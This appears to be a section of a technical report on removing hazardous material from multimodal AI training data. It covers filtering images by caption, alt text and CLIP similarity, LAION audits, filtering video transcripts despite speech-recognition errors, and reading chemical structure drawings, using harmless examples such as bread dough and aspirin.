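A growing share of the videos that YouTube removes have already been watched. In the last quarter of 2017, 74.8% of removed videos had no views when YouTube removed them. That share was 54.9% in the report current in March 2025 and about 38% between July and September 2025, according to *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* in The Business Standard, a Bangladeshi newspaper. In the March 2025 report, 1.27% of the removed videos, or about 120,000, had more than 10,000 views. View counts don't show how long a video was online, and a program can copy a video that nobody has watched, but many removed videos were evidently public for a while.

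Anyone who has already downloaded a video keeps their copy if the platform later removes it. But if a collection is distributed as a list of links, as CommonPool is, people who download it after the removal don't get the video.

A developer with stored files could imitate this by checking each link shortly before training and dropping videos that are no longer online. The check takes little effort and would catch some overt weapons instructions that the platform found late, but most of the dropped videos would be harmless. Individual removals for "harmful or dangerous" content made up 0.6% of the 97.8 million videos that YouTube took down between April and June 2026, and people also delete their own videos for many reasons.

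Moderation on the same platform can also change between two rounds of data collection. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that in January 2025 Meta switched off a significant part of the automated systems it had used to find harmful content before anyone reported it. The fourfold increase in the headline comes from a campaign group and does not concern weapons instructions. But videos collected from Facebook before and after that month went through different filters, even if the developer collected them in the same way.

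## Filtering images by their captions and surrounding text

The easiest way to extend a text filter to images is to run it on the text that accompanies them and remove any image whose text it flags. The two-stage text filter that O'Brien and colleagues built could do this with little change. How much the filter catches depends mainly on which accompanying text the developer gives it.

Suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for fermenting bread dough. A recipe on a baking website includes a figure of four photographs of dough in a glass jar. A rubber band round the jar marks the dough's starting level, the dough is higher in each successive photograph, and the last one has a tick beside it. The figure shows a beginner how far to let dough rise before shaping it, which is hard to judge from a written recipe. Its caption is "How far to let it go" and its alt text is "four jars on a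 kitchen counter". The recipe contains terms from the developer's keyword list, such as "sourdough starter" and "bulk fermentation". Somebody has also copied the figure to a photo-sharing site, with the alt text "Saturday project".

### Caption, alt text, page and similarity

The narrowest filter checks only the caption printed with the image. A developer can also check the alt text, or check it instead of the caption. In image-text pairs collected from the web, alt text is often the only text available.

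Checking the whole page gives the filter far more text to use, but it removes every picture on a flagged page, including unrelated ones such as logos and portraits. It also requires the page's text. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how volunteers built LAION-400M, the forerunner of LAION-5B, from Common Crawl files that list a page's links and image tags but leave out its text. A developer who has only such a collection would have to download the pages again.

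The last option compares the picture itself with a written description of the hazard. CLIP turns a picture into a vector *a* and a piece of text into a vector *b* of the same length, and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The developer writes descriptions such as "bread dough rising in a jar" and removes any picture whose match score with at least one description is above a threshold. A picture of pancake batter in a jar might score nearly as high as one of dough, so a threshold low enough to remove most pictures of dough will also remove some of batter.

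For sexual content, LAION-400M used a ranking instead of a threshold. It compared each picture with a list of categories, some harmless ("selfie", "landscape") and some sexual. It tagged the picture as not safe for work if the two best matches were both sexual, and as unsure if only one was. A ranking avoids choosing a threshold, but the result depends on which harmless categories are in the list. For example, a picture of pancake batter might be matched to "rising dough" if the list has no "pancake batter" category.

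Similarity scoring takes more computation than looking up words, though not much. Schuhmann reports that one consumer graphics card can compute vectors for 100 million images in 20 hours. At that rate, one card could process all 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B in about seven weeks. Developers who use CLIP to discard mismatched pairs have already computed the vectors and only need to compare them with a few more descriptions.

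| What the filter checks | Figure on the recipe page | Copy on the photo-sharing site |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | Missed, because "How far to let it go" contains no listed term | Missed, because there is no caption |
| Alt text | Missed, because jars and counters are not on the list | Missed, because "Saturday project" could describe anything |
| Page text | Caught, along with every other picture on the page | Missed, because the page has no recipe |
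| CLIP similarity to "bread dough rising in a jar" | Probably caught | Probably caught, because the picture is the same |

CLIP does best here partly because dough in a jar is easy to describe and recognise. It would probably give a similar score to a photograph of dough that taught the viewer nothing about when to stop. A line graph of height against time for the same four stages would contain much the same information but look nothing like dough.

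### Removing documents, passages or images

The developer has a further choice with an interleaved document, because the filter may flag only one part of it. For example, the recipe might be in the middle of a long article that begins with the bakery's history and ends with advice on storing flour.

The simplest option is to remove the whole article, as O'Brien and colleagues do with text documents. This removes the entire recipe from that page, but it also removes the history and the advice on flour, and it leaves copies on other sites.

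Removing only the flagged passage and its images keeps the rest of the article, but the developer needs a rule for deciding which images belong to the passage. Choosing the nearest image usually works on a web page. In a scientific paper, a figure may be a page away from the text that discusses it, or at the end, so the same rule could remove a harmless figure and keep the revealing one. Following references such as "see Figure 2" would be more reliable where authors include them. If the bakery's article ends with a gallery that repeats the last photograph of the jar, neither rule would remove that copy.

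Removing only the images leaves the written instructions, including any description of what the images showed. This makes sense if the developer considers the text acceptable and is worried only about what the images add, for instance in a news article that discusses a technique in general terms but reproduces a detailed diagram.

An unmodified text filter run on separate passages can also do the opposite, deleting the recipe and leaving the photographs. The text around the photographs is then only a history and some advice on flour, so no later check of that text will find them. Removing the whole document is therefore the safer default for web pages and papers. Removing passages is more useful for very long documents, such as textbooks, in which the flagged part is small.

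### Why accurate captions still miss pictures

People write captions for readers who can see the picture, so they have little reason to describe what it shows. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) compares captions with alt text for 96,918 Wikipedia images. One photograph has a caption about Cavendish bananas being the main variety on the world market, while its alt text describes a grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas. A filter searching for "Cavendish" would match only the caption, and neither text explains how to do anything. Across the dataset, captions contain more proper names, while alt text contains more adjectives and common nouns.

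Much alt text is missing or useless. From a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, Kreiss and colleagues estimated that about 91% of images had a caption but only 6% had alt text, and some of that was just "alt text" or "Image". In a survey of a million home pages, the accessibility group WebAIM (2019) found that 33.6% of images had no alt text. Of the alt text present, 16.8% was repetitive or of doubtful use, such as a file name. The problem has persisted. WebAIM's 2025 survey found missing, repetitive or questionable alt text on nearly a third of images, according to DesignRush's *94.8% of Home Pages Fail WCAG*. Home pages contain more logos and banners than pages of laboratory instructions do, so the home-page figures are only a rough guide.

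Collections filtered with CLIP have better captions. LAION-400M reports that a manual check of 3,456 pairs found only three bad captions. But an accurate caption, such as "Four jars on a kitchen counter", can still be no help to a hazard filter.

Length matters too. Suppose that writing about fermentation contains a listed term once every 100 words on average, and that the terms occur independently. A passage of *n* words then contains λ = *n*/100 of them on average, and the probabilities of finding at least one and at least two are

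*P*(at least one) = 1 − *e*^(−λ)

*P*(at least two) = 1 − *e*^(−λ) (1 + λ)

| Text | At least one term | At least two terms |
|---|---|---|
| Page of 1,000 words | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Caption of 50 words | 39% | 9% |
| Caption of 10 words | 10% | 0.5% |

Captions may well use technical terms more densely than running text, so real results could be better. But requiring one term instead of two would raise recall only modestly for short captions, and it would remove more harmless pictures, such as photographs of car engines captioned "starter".

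For scientific figures, a developer can also check the passages of the paper that discuss the figure, as long as the figure is still attached to the paper. Once someone reposts it on a slide-sharing site or a blog, the filter can use only the text on the new page.

LAION-400M identified duplicates by web address and alt text together, so the same image with a different caption counted as a new item. A developer could instead group copies with perceptual hashes and remove the whole group if the filter flags the text of any copy. In the bread example, flagging the recipe page's text would then also remove the copy on the photo-sharing site.

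### Captions written by a model

Many developers now have a model write new captions for their training images, because better captions produce better models. The new captions change what a text filter can find.

Recaptioning can restore images that filters would otherwise remove from the data. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) point out that common filters discard 60% to 90% of collected image-text pairs, often because of text such as "Image Not Found", even if the image is good. They gave such images machine-written captions and trained better versions of CLIP as a result. A photograph of a laboratory procedure that was discarded for its useless caption can return in the same way, and the new caption may describe what only the picture showed before. A developer therefore has to run the hazard filter after recaptioning, even if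 it has already filtered the original text.

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) recaptioned about 1.3 billion web images. The average caption length rose from about 10 to about 49, close to the difference between the short and long captions in the calculation above. GPT-4V, a multimodal model, rated the new captions 4.14 out of 5 for quality and match with the image, up from 3.71 for the originals.

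Longer captions do not necessarily contain the right words. One of Li and colleagues' images was originally captioned "Western Kingbird". The new caption describes a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch but does not name the species. *CapsFusion* (2023) found more generally that machine captions replace specific facts about the world with generic concepts. Nguyen and colleagues found that machine captions individually contain more visual detail but are less varied as a group, which would make it harder for a filter to tell similar pictures apart.

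An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of what is lost when machine-written captions replace the originals. They trained a CLIP model only on machine captions and tested how well it could name the subjects of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. It got 36.0% right, compared with 69.7% for a model trained on the original captions. Some of the gap may arise because ImageNet's labels are short and the machine captions are long. A model trained on four-fifths original captions and one-fifth machine captions scored 69.2%, and it was better than the originals-only model at matching pictures with full descriptions.

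For the jar of dough, a captioning model might write, "Four photographs of pale dough in a glass jar with a rubber band round it. The dough is higher in each photograph." This describes the procedure quite well, but the keyword list would miss it because it lacks terms like "starter" or "bulk fermentation", so in a cascade the classifier would never receive it. A developer should therefore run the classifier directly on machine captions and train it on plain descriptions of procedures as well as technical prose. Keeping the original caption alongside the machine caption would preserve names like "Western Kingbird", and the developer could remove the picture if the filter flags either caption. *CapsFusion* merges the two into a single caption, which could also work if the merged text keeps the name.

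Machine captions contain errors as well as omissions. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that raised the share of captions free of invented details from 48.3% to 77.9%, so more than one in five still had some. According to *BLIP3-KALE* (2024), a collection that combines machine captions with facts from alt text, invented details are a particular problem in images that contain a lot of text. These include labelled diagrams, which are among the images most likely to set out a procedure. The filter can therefore remove a harmless diagram because of an invented detail or miss a hazardous one because of a misread label.

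These studies measured how well captions match pictures and how useful the captions are for training, but not how many additional hazardous pictures a text filter would find after recaptioning. A developer who relies on recaptioning needs to test that on its own examples.

### What audits of LAION found

The LAION collections show how filtering by text and similarity works in practice, though for sexual and hateful content instead of weapons. The similarity ranking performed poorly in LAION-400M's own small check of 3,456 samples by hand. It caught four of the 12 samples that were not safe for work and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones, a recall of 33% and a precision of 5%. With only 12 positive examples, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Schuhmann did not consider this a problem, because less than 1% of the collection was affected. But if the sample was typical, the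 ranking missed nearly a million images that were not safe for work among the collection's 413 million.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined how often harmful text and harmful pictures occur together. They ran a hate-speech classifier on the alt text of 12.8 million image-text pairs from the English part of LAION-5B, and compared its scores with those from an image classifier that LAION had used to tag pictures as not safe for work. The scores correlated only weakly (0.23 for hateful text). About 6% of the flagged pictures had alt text that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest.

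Birhane and colleagues were mainly concerned that an image filter leaves harmful text behind, and they found inoffensive pictures with extremely toxic alt text. Their figures also imply that a filter on hateful alt text would have missed about 94% of the pictures that LAION's image classifier flagged. That figure overstates the weakness of text filtering, because the image classifier looked for sexual content and many sexual pictures have no hateful text. A fair test for hazardous procedures would have both classifiers look for the same content. Still, the result supports Birhane and colleagues' advice to filter text and images together.

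They also found a higher share of hateful, targeted or aggressive alt text in the larger collection (0.344%) than in LAION-400M (0.298%). This may be partly because LAION had lowered the CLIP similarity score required for inclusion from 0.3 to 0.28. Raising the threshold again would not solve the problem, because the score measures how well the text matches the image, and a hateful caption can match it closely.

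#### Illegal images that passed the filters

LAION had a stricter procedure for images of child sexual abuse. It discarded possibly sexual pictures if their text contained words related to children, or if CLIP rated the picture as similar to such words. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) checked LAION-5B for remaining abuse images by comparing its images with fingerprints of known illegal material, searching for images similar to those found, and applying classifiers. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

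After withdrawing the collection, LAION (2024) obtained about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and more from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links that matched. A Canadian list of 14 million hashes matched 1,129 links, while a British list of 2.2 million matched 18. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on links to material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. The lists cover only reported files, so the collection may have included links to other such material.

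LAION also changed its general filter. The cleaned research version excludes a picture if the image classifier scores it above 0.95 out of 1 for being unsafe and a keyword filter also flags its text. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the collection. A second version, intended to exclude most sexual content, lowers the threshold to 0.45 and excludes 176 million pairs, or 3.0%. Researchers must state their affiliation to get either version. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own and recommended that anyone collecting web images also use expert hash lists.

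Developers who use the cleaned collection may still want to filter it again. *MONET* (2026), a collection of images for training image generators, accepted LAION images only if they were in the stricter version, which excluded 1.29 million. It then combined the remaining images with others from different sources, ran three image classifiers on the combined set, and removed another 1.19 million. Some of those came from the other sources, and the rule was deliberately strict, since a flag from one classifier was enough to remove an image. Finally, an inspection of the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known explicit images found nothing more to remove. This search doesn't depend on captions, but it covers only images similar to the chosen examples.

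LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the illegal images matched in LAION-5B scored above 0.99, so the image classifier had recognised them as explicit. LAION had kept explicit images in the collection with a tag, and relied on words and similarity scores to separate the illegal ones from the legal ones. A filter for hazardous laboratory pictures might fail in a similar way. CLIP can probably recognise a laboratory bench, but whether the work on it is hazardous may depend on a detail that neither the caption nor the similarity score reflects.

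## Filtering the speech in instructional video

A video usually contains far more words than a picture and its caption. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 1,500 words in a ten-minute demonstration, while a web image may have a ten-word caption. Once software has transcribed the speech, a text filter can check the transcript like any other document. How much the filter catches depends on whether the presenter says the relevant technical terms and whether the software transcribes them correctly.

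### From speech to training text

Speech recognition software first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers for the strength of each pitch at each moment. A neural network processes the grid and produces the transcript one token at a time. It gives each possible next token *w*ₜ a probability that depends on the sound and on the tokens already written:

*P*(*w*ₜ | sound, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

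Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, uses the earlier words to help identify each new one. This helps with mumbled everyday speech, but it can also make Whisper replace a rare term with a common phrase that sounds like it. In a bread-making video, "autolyse" (a rest for the flour and water before kneading) might come out as "auto lease".

Developers have used video speech as training text for years. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) included subtitles from 173,651 YouTube videos in *The Pile*, a public text collection. They found the videos with mostly educational search terms and used only subtitles written by people, which make up 0.6% of the collection. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and used Whisper to transcribe over 1.1 million openly licensed videos, or more than 470,000 hours. They left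 out an existing collection, YouTube Commons, because they could not be confident that the real copyright holders had granted the licences.

Collections also differ in whether they include machine-made subtitles. *Beyond Film Subtitles* (2024) excludes them, while *The TUB Sign Language Corpus Collection* (2025) includes them on the grounds that they are better than nothing. A filter that works well on one collection may therefore do worse on another.

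Less is known about commercial models. In 2024 the New York Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the work, that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4 on the text. They said Google had transcribed YouTube videos too. Google replied that its models "are trained on some YouTube content" under agreements with creators, and OpenAI said only that it curates a unique dataset for each model. At 150 words a minute, a million hours comes to about nine billion words, or 0.3% of the three trillion words the article gives for the largest training sets. That small share may still include many spoken demonstrations that nobody has written up.

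#### Lawsuits and disclosures since 2024

Court cases have so far revealed little about transcription. In August 2024 a YouTube creator, David Millette, sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that they had covertly transcribed "millions" of videos, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2024). In the OpenAI case, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Davila, 2025) dismissed the state-law claims, which the plaintiffs no longer defended, and let the copyright claim proceed, but made no finding about what OpenAI transcribed. A New York court is handling about a dozen other copyright cases against OpenAI together. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the judge there had not yet decided whether training on copyrighted works is fair use.

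Newer suits mostly concern the videos themselves. Judges have allowed claims over scraped YouTube videos to proceed against Snap, ByteDance and Apple (TechCentral.ie, *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*) and against Runway AI (Lidgett, 2026, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). The Apple and ByteDance cases concern models that generate video. One of the Apple plaintiffs has also sued OpenAI, and a hearing on whether to dismiss that case is set for 17 December 2026 (Ted Entertainment, 2026, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint*). None of these rulings establishes that the allegations are true, but if they are, the companies have copied frames as well as speech.

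A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a description of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes their disclosures as general and well short of details about specific datasets. Outsiders therefore still depend mainly on press reports to learn which commercial models were trained on transcripts.

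### How transcripts differ from prose

*HowToCaption* (2023), which uses a language model to turn subtitles into descriptions of video, reproduces the raw subtitles of a man treating a new septic system. He pours in a product "right here in this two-inch", and then "it goes right out there". As with the gardener's "like so", these phrases mean little without the picture. The subtitles also have no full stops or capital letters, and begin with a greeting instead of a title.

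Missing punctuation hardly affects a keyword search, but it matters more to a classifier trained on well-edited text. It made it impossible to count the sentences in the TUB collection's automatic subtitles. Whisper adds punctuation, so the problem depends on the recogniser. Transcripts lack headings whichever recogniser is used. A scientific paper has a title and a methods section, whereas a presenter may move between small talk and a procedure. Software that cuts the transcript into equal segments may also split the procedure between two of them, so that neither looks hazardous enough to flag.

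The rewritten lectures in O'Brien and colleagues' training set cover only some of this, because they prompted the language model to keep all technical terminology and numerical data and to add clear transitions between topics. The lectures therefore gave the classifier examples of a lecturer's style, but probably with every term spelled correctly. A real transcript may contain "auto lease" or "right here" in place of the correct term.

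### Error rates for technical terms

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added and *N* the number actually spoken. Every word counts equally, so a good overall rate can hide serious errors. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) notes that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. If a 1,500-word demonstration contains 15 listed terms and the recogniser replaces each with a single wrong word, the word error rate rises by one percentage point, but a keyword filter would miss all of them.

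Tests on medical and scientific speech confirm that overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on technical terms. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (Schuster, Trögele and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 recognisers on simulated doctor-patient conversations in German. The best had word error rates below 3% in some cases, while others did much worse, particularly on medical terms and dialect. *MUSCAT* (2026) tested four recognisers, including Whisper, on recordings of people discussing scientific papers. All four had difficulty with words from the papers that did not occur in a general collection. *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming* (2026) examined speech during endoscopy and found that adapting a recogniser to background noise improved its accuracy on medical terms even where the overall error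 rate barely changed.

*S³-Bench* (2026) reports error rates for Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, a small recent speech recogniser. Its three error rates on scientific terminology were 18.5%, 27.8% and 42.9%, which fell to 9.0%, 15.4% and 25.6% after fine-tuning on such terms. Its two error rates on abbreviations were 5.5% and 33.2%, and fine-tuning on synthetic speech roughly halved both. Larger recognisers may well do better, but a developer with a million hours to transcribe has a reason to choose a small one.

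Error rates may be higher than these for a hazard filter's keywords, because those words are rare in ordinary writing and speech recognisers tend to make the most errors on rare words. Subtitles written by people, like those in The Pile, should contain fewer such errors.

### Recognition errors and the two-term rule

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword stage requires two listed terms. Suppose a presenter says *n* listed terms and the recogniser gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the classifier receives the transcript is

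*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted parts are the probabilities that no term survives and that exactly one survives. With *p* = 0.8, a transcript with two terms reaches the classifier 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and one with five terms reaches it 99% of the time.

| Terms spoken | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 90% |
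| 3 | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 91% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The rule can therefore catch a video with a talkative presenter even when the speech recogniser is mediocre. It misses a video whose presenter names the technique once and then works in near silence, even if the transcript is perfect, and that kind of video conveys most of the procedure visually.

The 99% figure is too optimistic, because errors on the same term tend to repeat. The speaker's accent, the microphone and the recogniser are the same each time, and once "auto lease" is in the transcript, the recogniser is more likely to write it again. In the extreme case, the recogniser has a 0.8 probability of getting a given term right throughout a video and otherwise gets it wrong throughout. A video that mentions a single term five times then reaches the classifier at most 80% of the time. If it mentions one term three times and another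 twice, the figure is 96% under a rule that counts every mention, but only 64% if the rule requires two different terms. A strong accent or a noisy room can also make the recogniser get every term in a video wrong, which lowers the figures further.

Errors can also repeat across videos. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Hausa, measures the share of medical terms that a recogniser misses, using a test in which 66 terms occur 790 times. A recogniser with a 20% miss rate on such a test could miss every term a fifth of the time, or always miss a few common ones. The second case is worse for a hazard filter, because it would repeatedly miss videos of the same procedure. A developer should therefore measure accuracy for each term as well as the average.

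A transcript with a garbled term can still be harmful, because the sentences around it may describe every step. If the developer also trains on the audio, the recogniser's mistakes affect the filter but not the audio the model learns from.

### Remedies and their costs

The developer can add realistic transcripts to the classifier's training examples. One way is to convert labelled documents to speech, run the audio through the same recogniser and give each transcript its document's label. This exposes the classifier to the recogniser's typical mistakes. Synthetic speech is tidier than a person talking while working, so the developer would still need some real transcripts labelled by experts.

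Better training helps only if the classifier receives the transcripts, so the developer should consider skipping the keyword stage for video. The videos in The Common Pile average 26 minutes, or about 5,000 tokens of speech. The 1.1 million transcripts would contain about an eighth as much text as the 35 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged, assuming those documents were of average length. Running the classifier on those documents took about 0.25% of the computation used for training, so adding the transcripts would require very little extra computation.

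Developers who keep the keyword list can match by sound instead. The software converts the listed terms and the transcript into phonetic spelling and looks for close matches, so "auto lease" in a transcript matches the listed term "autolyse". This takes little computation, but it also flags videos about car leasing. Short terms would cause the most false matches, and requiring a second listed term to match would remove many of them.

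The nearest published test is *MedSpeak* (2026), which corrects transcripts of spoken medical exam questions using a fine-tuned language model and a network linking terms that sound alike or have related meanings. It reduced the word error rate from 7.72% to 2.99%. A fine-tuned comparison system without these links reached 3.58%, so most of the gain seems to come from fine-tuning. Exam questions also provide more context for correcting errors than vague speech such as "it goes right out there". Any such correction can insert a technical term that nobody said, and the Hausa study's measure would not show this because it counts only missed terms.

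Combining the speech with the video's title and on-screen text is probably more useful than either kind of correction, because the uploader usually typed those words. If the title contains one listed term, the filter needs only one more from the speech. With two spoken terms and *p* = 0.8, the chance of reaching the classifier rises from 64% to 96%. Lowering the threshold to one term would have the same effect but would also send on every video that mentions a listed term in passing. Titles are easier to check than on-screen text. Sampling one frame every ten seconds from The Common Pile's videos would produce about 170 million frames, although many would show the same slide.

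When the filter flags a transcript, the developer should also remove the video's frames and audio, which is harder if they are in another collection. Panda-70M, the dataset at issue in the Apple case, is an index of YouTube videos by address, video ID and timestamp, according to PhoneArena's *Apple accused of scraping millions of YouTube videos*. A developer could use the IDs to remove every clip from a flagged video. Checking only the few seconds of speech in each clip would be much less effective, because the presenter may have named the procedure ten minutes earlier.

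Removing whole videos discards more harmless material when the videos are longer. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless 400-word stretches, and these errors are independent, it would remove about 1% of harmless 26-minute videos but more than 4% of harmless two-hour lectures. For long recordings, the developer could remove only the flagged part and several minutes on either side, but this might leave in a later close-up of the result.

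If a demonstration has background music but no speech, these remedies work only when its title or on-screen text reveals the subject. When neither does, the developer needs a classifier that examines the frames.

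## Reading chemical structures, reaction schemes and apparatus drawings

A drawn molecule is easier for a filter to check than a silent video, because chemists have exact rules for writing molecules as text. Software can apply those rules and compare the result with a list of controlled chemicals, even if the page never names the molecule. Most drawings of apparatus and laboratory procedures have no such rules, so a filter has to interpret them.

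### Writing a molecule as text

Chemists usually draw aspirin as a hexagon with two short side chains. Each corner or unlabelled line end is a carbon atom, a double line is a double bond, and letters mark other atoms, such as O for oxygen. The drawing omits most of the hydrogen and shows nine carbon and four oxygen atoms, joined by 13 bonds.

SMILES, the most common text notation, lists the atoms along a path through the molecule:

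`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

The first `C` is the carbon at the end of one side chain. The next carbon has a double-bonded oxygen, written in brackets because it branches off the path. Another oxygen connects the chain to the ring, `c1ccccc1`, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close it. The acid group, `C(=O)O`, is attached to the neighbouring ring carbon.

A path that starts at the other end gives `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which is also aspirin. Software therefore rewrites every string in a canonical form, a single spelling chosen by a fixed rule, before comparing molecules. Another notation, InChI, is designed to give each molecule one standard string:

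`InChI=1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8-5-3-2-4-7(8)9(11)12/h2-5H,1H3,(H,11,12)`

A molecule's InChI contains its formula, the connections between its numbered atoms and the positions of its hydrogens. The InChIKey, a 27-character code computed from the InChI, is convenient for looking up molecules in a database.

Text filters also need this conversion because papers and databases print SMILES strings as ordinary text. A keyword list with only one of the two SMILES strings for aspirin would miss the other.

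### From the page to the string

Optical chemical structure recognition has to find a drawing before it can convert it. *PatCID* (Morin, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that processed 93.5 million patent pages. One program crops out apparent chemical drawings. A second sorts the cropped images into single molecules, drawings of whole families of compounds, and background. A third converts the single molecules to SMILES. The system extracted 80.7 million drawings, showing 13.8 million different molecules.

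According to *MolSight* (2025), early converters used handwritten rules to trace the lines, recognise the letters and assemble the molecule, and small changes to an image could greatly reduce their accuracy. Current systems use neural networks. Some, such as DECIMER and MolParser, generate the string directly from the image, much as a captioning model generates a sentence. The system in *MolScribe* (2022) first predicts the position of each atom and the type of each bond, then assembles them into a graph, a network of atoms connected by bonds. For aspirin, it would have to find all 13 atoms, including the unlabelled carbons, and all 13 bonds. If the drawing abbreviated a side chain to "OAc", the system would also have to expand the abbreviation. Ordinary chemistry software can then convert the graph to a SMILES string.

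The usual test counts an answer as correct only if the whole molecule is right. Software that got each atom and bond right 99% of the time, independently, would get all of aspirin (13 atoms and 13 bonds, not counting hydrogen) right 0.99²⁶ = 77% of the time, but a molecule with 40 atoms and 43 bonds only 0.99⁸³ = 43% of the time. A small error can also produce a different real compound. Without its first six characters, the SMILES string for aspirin describes salicylic acid, which is used in wart treatments.

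Errors also accumulate between stages. On a random sample of patents, PatCID's programs found 86.3% of the drawings, sorted 84.6% of the single molecules correctly and converted 63.0% of those correctly:

0.863 × 0.846 × 0.630 = 0.46

The complete system therefore recovered 46% of the molecules. Even a perfect converter would raise this only to 73%. A filter may do better on a whole document, because patents and papers often draw the same molecule several times.

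### Accuracy on clean and real drawings

Leading systems correctly read more than 90% of the chemical structure drawings in a standard test set from United States patents. Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026) compare their system, OCSRGlyph, with earlier ones on this test set in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*. The systems do much worse on the drawings that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected from 820 recent chemistry papers for *MolRecBench-Wild*.

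| System | Standard patent test | Random patents (PatCID) | Difficult journal drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSRGlyph | 93.9% | – | – |
| MolNexTR | 93.8% | – | 40.9% |
| MolParser | 93.0% | – | – |
| MolScribe | 92.6% | 75.9% | 41.1% |
| DECIMER | – | 67.2% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 19.7% |

The columns differ in how strictly they treat the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, which matters for many molecules other than aspirin. MolScribe had also trained on some of the images in the PatCID sample. The journal scores are probably lower than they would be for a typical journal, because Yang and colleagues selected the 5,029 drawings to cover many difficulties, such as coloured backgrounds, overlapping arrows and unusual bonds. Even so, a developer can't assume that a system with 93% accuracy on patents will perform similarly on journal figures.

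Artificially degraded images are a poor substitute for real ones. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, trained a general multimodal model on computer-drawn molecules. The model correctly converted 95.0% of clean drawings and 91.4% of drawings with simulated scanning faults, watermarks and noise, but only 15.4% of real figures from American Chemical Society journals.

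Increasing the number of computer-drawn molecules in the training data from 200,000 to seven million did not consistently improve accuracy on other computer-drawn images. Real labelled drawings helped much more. Accuracy on the journal figures was 37% when real drawings made up about 10% of the training data, and 46% when they made up about 50%. The best model in the study, which was built on a different general model, reached 49%.

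About 72% of the first model's outputs for the journal figures were valid SMILES strings, but only 15% were correct, so checking validity would miss most of its errors. A filter would compare the wrong molecules with its list, find no match and let the drawings through. Counting only the drawings that fail to convert would therefore greatly understate the number missed.

Hand-drawn structures, such as those in laboratory notebooks and on whiteboards, vary even more. Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues adapted DECIMER to them in *Advancements in hand-drawn chemical structure recognition through an enhanced DECIMER architecture* (2024). *Atom-Level Optical Chemical Structure Recognition with Limited Supervision* (2024) concludes that recognizing such drawings reliably remains a challenge. It also reports that its own system and a version of DECIMER tended to fail on different drawings, and that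 combining them improved the results.

A hazard filter could run two systems and flag a drawing if either output matches the list. On the difficult journal drawings, at least one of MolScribe and DECIMER would be correct 55% of the time if their errors were independent, and 64% at most. Running a second system would add only modest processing time. *MolParser* (2024) reports speeds of 40 images a second for its most accurate version and over 130 for its smallest. At 40 a second, the 1.13 million chemical-structure figures in the BIOMEDICA collection would take about eight hours if each contained one drawing.

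### Reaction schemes

A reaction scheme shows how one set of molecules turns into another, often with the temperature, time and solvent written over an arrow. This is closer to a procedure than a single structure is. In the usual school preparation of aspirin, salicylic acid reacts with acetic anhydride to give aspirin and acetic acid. An extension of SMILES writes this with dots between molecules and `>>` for the arrow:

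`Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.CC(=O)OC(C)=O>>CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.CC(=O)O`

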